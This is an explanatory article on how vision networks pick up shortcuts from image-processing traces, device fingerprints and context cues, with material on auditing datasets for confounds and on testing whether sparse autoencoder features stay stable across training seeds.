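Saving a photograph as a JPEG discards fine detail, and software may also resize or sharpen it. These steps, like the camera's lens and sensor, leave faint patterns in the pixels. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested whether 47 networks represent such traces. They processed ImageNet photographs in randomly chosen ways and trained a linear classifier to identify the processing from each network's activations. With networks trained to match images and captions, such as CLIP, accuracy could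 exceed 80% for JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing, where guessing would give 17 to 33%. Even with 95% of the picture hidden, a classifier could identify the camera's manufacturer from the activations of any of these networks more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

The traces can also affect which images a network treats as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, and used each photograph to search for its partner. One network almost always found the partner when the other photographs in the collection came from the partner's type of camera, but its success rate fell below 85% when they came from the same type as the search photograph.

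When researchers assigned JPEG settings and other processing to photographs at random, networks recognised objects almost as well as when all the photographs had the same processing. The traces that cameras and processing leave in an image matter mainly when they correlate with the class. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that they sometimes do. For example, in a large collection of captioned web images, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

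In ImageNet, the association between class and JPEG settings is only 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test a stronger association, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each class one of 22 JPEG settings and applied it to a varying share of the class's images. As the share rose, JPEG settings became easier to read from the activations, and accuracy on ordinary photographs eventually fell. Camera make and aperture also became easier to read, although the researchers had changed only the compression. About 45 of the 1,000 classes shared each setting despite being unrelated, so a unit that responded to the setting would have seemed to detect something those classes had in common.

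A background swap does not remove traces of image processing, because the object's pixels carry them into the new picture. Suppose most of the shark and airliner photographs came from an agency that sharpened its pictures. A unit that responded to sharpening could then show a large object effect in both classes, which could be mistaken for a response to a visual feature that sharks and airliners share. Boulders cut from the same agency's photographs would reveal the mistake by producing a similar effect. Another check is to sharpen, blur and recompress whole photographs and see whether the activation changes.

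Traces can matter even more when all the images come from a few machines. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into the body and records the resulting ultrasound. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, compared four devices of the same model and found that they differed in noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. They corrected images of patients and healthy people for the known faults, but a network could still identify the device perfectly. Given only a 3 by 3 millimetre patch at several wavelengths, it still had a nearly perfect ranking score of 0.98.

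They then trained networks to diagnose peripheral artery disease using images from two devices, with disease more common in the images from one. These networks did well on test images with the same imbalance, but got steadily worse as the imbalance weakened or reversed. When device and disease matched completely in training, the diagnosis depended only on the device. Networks trained on balanced images did about equally well in every test. Balancing also works against unknown traces of the device, because it makes everything about the device useless for predicting the disease.

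### Auditing a dataset before training

Balancing requires knowing which property to balance. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, describe G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration that searches a dataset for candidates. For every attribute recorded with the images, it estimates:

- *utility*, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label;
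- *detectability*, which is how well a network can infer the attribute from the image.

An attribute that is high on both could become a shortcut. The table gives the results for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin lesion photographs labelled malignant or benign.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
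| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Image height is a confound that few people would have thought to list. The network could infer an image's original height even after the researchers had resized and cropped all the images to the same dimensions, probably because height indicates which camera or clinic produced the image. Drenkow and colleagues estimate that even a shortcut with utility this small could, in the worst case, lower a classifier's ranking score by about 0.2 when the association disappears.

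An audit can rank only attributes that somebody has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (August 2026) gives the example of a dataset from two clinics, one of them a cancer clinic whose photographs often include rulers for tracking tumours. If nobody has recorded the rulers, the audit cannot list them, although the clinic's name or the image size may lead a researcher to them. Recorded attributes do not have to be visible, since the tool's forerunner, *Data AUDIT* (2023), reliably identified artefacts in medical images that were nearly imperceptible to people.

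For the shark and airliner unit, a researcher could audit image size, file size, JPEG quality, year and source website, with "shark or airliner" as one label and "anything else" as the other. The audit would show which attributes could explain the unit's response, and each of those would need its own controlled test.

### When there are several shortcuts

Dealing with one confound can make another look worse. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the UrbanCars dataset to study this. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object to its right. The classifier must tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a sedan, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant for a sedan. The two cues vary independently, so both match in 90.25%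 of images, only one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%.

Li and colleagues also found a shortcut in ImageNet itself. Many of its training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. When the team added a similar watermark to every test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4% overall but rose by 40 points on cartons.

"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" concludes that methods for reducing one shortcut often increase reliance on others, though this can depend on the measure. One example is a ResNet-50 trained on images in painting styles, which should make it rely less on texture. Adding a watermark raised its accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for a standard ResNet-50, which suggests that it relies more on the watermark. But the watermark lowered its overall accuracy by only 17.3 points, compared with 26.7 for the standard model, which suggests that it relies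 less on the watermark, although it was also less accurate to begin with.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how removing one shortcut can make another look worse even if the classifier relies on it no more than before. In a simplified classifier, each cue raises the score of the correct class if it fits that class and lowers it by the same amount if it conflicts:

margin = strength of the object + strengths of fitting cues − strengths of conflicting cues

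The classifier is right if the margin is above zero. Suppose a bird has a strength of 2, the background 4 and a watermark 3.

| Background | Watermark | Margin with both cues | Without background cue | Without either cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fits | Fits | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Conflicts | Fits | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Fits | Conflicts | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | −5 | −1 | 2 |

Removing the background cue makes the classifier wrong about birds with a conflicting watermark. The watermark's strength is still 3, but a fitting background no longer outweighs it. The lowest margin still improves, from −5 to −1.

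Alavi found the same pattern with a ResNet-50 and bird photographs in which both the background and a watermark predicted the class. Breaking the link between background and class lowered accuracy on birds with a conflicting watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Doing the same for the watermark lowered accuracy on birds with a conflicting background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% to 93.4% after the background change, 85.8% after the watermark change and 98.2% after both. Reporting only one combination could make either change look harmful.

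Several shortcuts can also mask each other's effects. Alavi added eight artificial cues, including a coloured tint and a border, to photographs of cats and dogs. Changing one cue rarely changed the prediction, because the others outweighed it. A test that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the scores found all eight. A classifier that still predicts "shark" after a background swap may still rely on the water, which is another reason to measure changes in the scores.

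Other results differ. In *MiMu* (2025), models given both a strong and a weak shortcut performed between the results for each alone. Stojnić and colleagues found that reducing a network's sensitivity to JPEG compression also reduced its sensitivity to other traces. This may be because different kinds of processing affect the same fine detail, while a background and a watermark have little in common. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that such tests mainly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts and do not show that it uses meaningful features.

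### Properties that never occur separately

Some properties cannot vary independently even in principle. For example, no edit can remove the edges from stripes and keep the stripes. Other properties could vary independently but in practice always appear together. Every airliner has both wings and a tail, so a researcher has to erase one to find out which of them a unit responds to, and this produces an aircraft unlike any in the training images.

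If the unit's activation stays high without the tail, the tail is not necessary to activate it. If the activation falls, the unit may respond to tails, or it may respond less to any aircraft that looks wrong. An equally strange edit, such as removing the nose, helps distinguish these possibilities. Training did not determine how a network should respond to a tailless airliner, so two networks that respond identically to every real photograph could respond differently to the edited one, and the result applies only to the network tested.

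Natural variation avoids strange images. The visible area of the tail and wings differs with the camera angle and type of aircraft, so a researcher can fit a formula to many photographs:

activation = constant + *b* × tail area + *c* × wing area

If *b* is large and *c* is near zero, the tail is the more likely cause. But the two areas tend to rise and fall together, which makes *b* harder to estimate. If their correlation is *r*, the uncertainty in *b* is 1 ÷ √(1 − *r*²) times what it would be if they varied independently. This factor is 2.3 for a correlation of 0.9 and 7.1 for 0.99, so matching the precision of the independent case would take about 5 and 50 times as many photographs, respectively. With a correlation of 1, no number of photographs would be enough.

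If the controls don't separate wings from tails, a researcher can say only that the unit responds to wings, tails or the combination. This is still useful, because it rules out the sky, if the background controls were sound, and predicts the unit's response to ordinary photographs as well as a more specific claim would. Which part was responsible would matter only for unusual pictures, such as a wreck without a tail.

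### Fungi and the case for context

People can also agree on what a unit responds to but disagree on whether that feature is a confound. Mushroom hunters look at the substrate, the material a fungus grows on, because some species grow only on certain kinds of wood. The birch polypore, for example, grows almost exclusively on birch. Schwalbe and colleagues cite research by Janoušková and colleagues in which fungus classifiers often used the substrate, even when it was not part of the class they were meant to recognise.

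The case for counting the substrate as a real feature is that it helps to identify the species. Suppose two equally common species look the same in photographs, but one grows on birch in 90% of cases and the other in 10%. A specimen photographed on birch then has a 90% probability of being the first species, while a classifier that ignored the tree could only guess. Context also helped in one of Alavi's experiments, which used four artificial cues. Removing a cue lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on images where the remaining cues all fitted the class, so the cues had evidently been useful when the network could not recognise the animal.

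The argument against relying on context is that it can be missing or misleading. For example, someone may pick a mushroom and photograph it on a wooden table. Schwalbe and colleagues argue that "a fox should still be a fox" whether it is on a road or in a field. Rulers in skin photographs are a harder case because they do carry information, since doctors measure lesions that worry them. But a classifier that relies on rulers is partly using the doctor's suspicion, which is unavailable when patients photograph themselves at home.

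A fungus feeds on its substrate, so the link between them should hold wherever both occur, whereas the link between tumours and rulers depends on how one clinic works. It seems right to let a fungus classifier use the tree if its users photograph mushrooms where they grow. But a unit that responds to birch bark in pictures of two species doesn't detect a similarity between the mushrooms themselves, even though it provides useful evidence. Singla and Feizi's rule counts only what belongs to the object's definition, so it would also class the bark as spurious. Because the bark may be reliable evidence without being a feature the mushrooms share, researchers should state whether they are testing for shared features or for reliable evidence.

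### Another dictionary, another feature

A direction in a sparse autoencoder that looks like "fin" may also be specific to one training run of the autoencoder rather than a feature of the classifier. Training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds learned different directions, many of which had no close counterpart in the other runs.

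Li tested whether directions that do seem to correspond also have the same effect. The study used DINOv2 and SigLIP in three settings that differed in network, layer or dictionary size. In each setting, Li trained five autoencoders on the same 4,000 photographs and paired up their directions so that partners pointed as nearly the same way as possible. Li then removed a direction from the network's activations, did the same separately with its partner, and compared the changes in the network's output:

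error = (size of the difference between the two changes)² ÷ (size of the first change)²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, if the second removal has the same kind of effect as the first but at half the strength, the error is 0.5² = 0.25, so the pair just passes.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the setting. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an autoencoder whose directions stayed random, so the agreement was not due to chance. Even in the best setting, about 30% of removals did not carry over to another seed. The autoencoders' training set was small, and more photographs might improve agreement.

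Partners can fail because they are active on different parts of the image. A cheaper check that Li added later compares what the two directions contribute to the layer itself:

layer error = 1 + *r*² − 2 × *r* × *c* × *p*

Here *c* is the cosine similarity of the directions, *p* is the cosine similarity of their activations across image patches, and *r* is the overall strength of the second direction's activations relative to the first's. Suppose the strengths are equal and *c* is 0.95. If *p* is also 0.95, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.195. If *p* is 0.6, the error rises to 0.86, although *c* is unchanged. With the same limit of 0.25, this check gave a different result from the full test for at most 1.3% of pairs in any setting on the first set of test images.

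Passing the controls shows that two directions have similar effects, but "fin" could still be the wrong name for either one. Li tried to check whether directions that passed kept their names, but could name too few of them using the photographs' object labels.

Whether sharks and airliners appear to share a feature could depend on the choice of dictionary. Two autoencoders could describe the layer's activations equally well, even if one has a single direction for fins of all kinds and the other has separate directions for sharks' fins and aircraft tails. A researcher should therefore train several autoencoders and repeat the background, colour and fin tests on each candidate's partners. If the single direction appears in only one autoencoder, the researcher can remove the separate shark and aircraft directions together and check whether this has the same effect as removing the single direction.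 Li cites evidence that groups of directions can recur across seeds when single directions do not, so the classifier may represent fins consistently even if no single direction does.
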